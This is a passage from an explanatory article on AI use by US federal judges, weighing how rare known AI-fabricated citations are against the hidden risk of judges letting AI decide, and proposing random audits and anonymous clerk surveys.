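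Tools connected to legal databases can reduce invented citations, but Jaitley and colleagues note that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a court decided, are harder to eliminate. Those errors also take longer to find, because a lawyer has to read the case as well as confirm that it exists.

### Few known cases among many decisions

One reply is that very few cases are known. If each of the 1,738 federal judges issued a hypothetical 100 orders or opinions a year, two withdrawn orders would be about one in 87,000. In both cases, the other side found the errors, the court corrected them, and there is no sign that they changed the result. Lebovits adds that judges have always relied on first drafts by clerks and interns, who also make mistakes, and thinks the fear of any single invented citation is overstated.

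This is good evidence against the claim that American federal courts regularly publish obvious AI fabrications. It is much weaker evidence against the worry that judges let AI decide for them, because those cases would rarely become known. In the survey, two of the 110 judges (1.8%) said they used AI to make decisions. If the respondents were representative, the true share could be from about 0.2% to 6.4%, or roughly four to 110 judges nationally. Some may have meant minor decisions about scheduling, and others may not have disclosed that they use AI this way.

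A court could get a better estimate by auditing a random sample of its decisions instead of waiting for complaints. Lebovits considers drafts, clerks' emails and logs of AI requests the best evidence of how someone wrote a judgment. New York's approved Microsoft tools already log requests and keep them for audit. If auditors examined 300 randomly chosen decisions and found no breaches, the court could be about 95% confident that the true breach rate was below 1%, provided the records would have revealed any breach.

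That condition would often not be met, since a clerk can use a chatbot on a private phone. So the court could also survey its clerks anonymously, asking what they think the rule allows, which tasks they have used AI for, and whether they told the judge.
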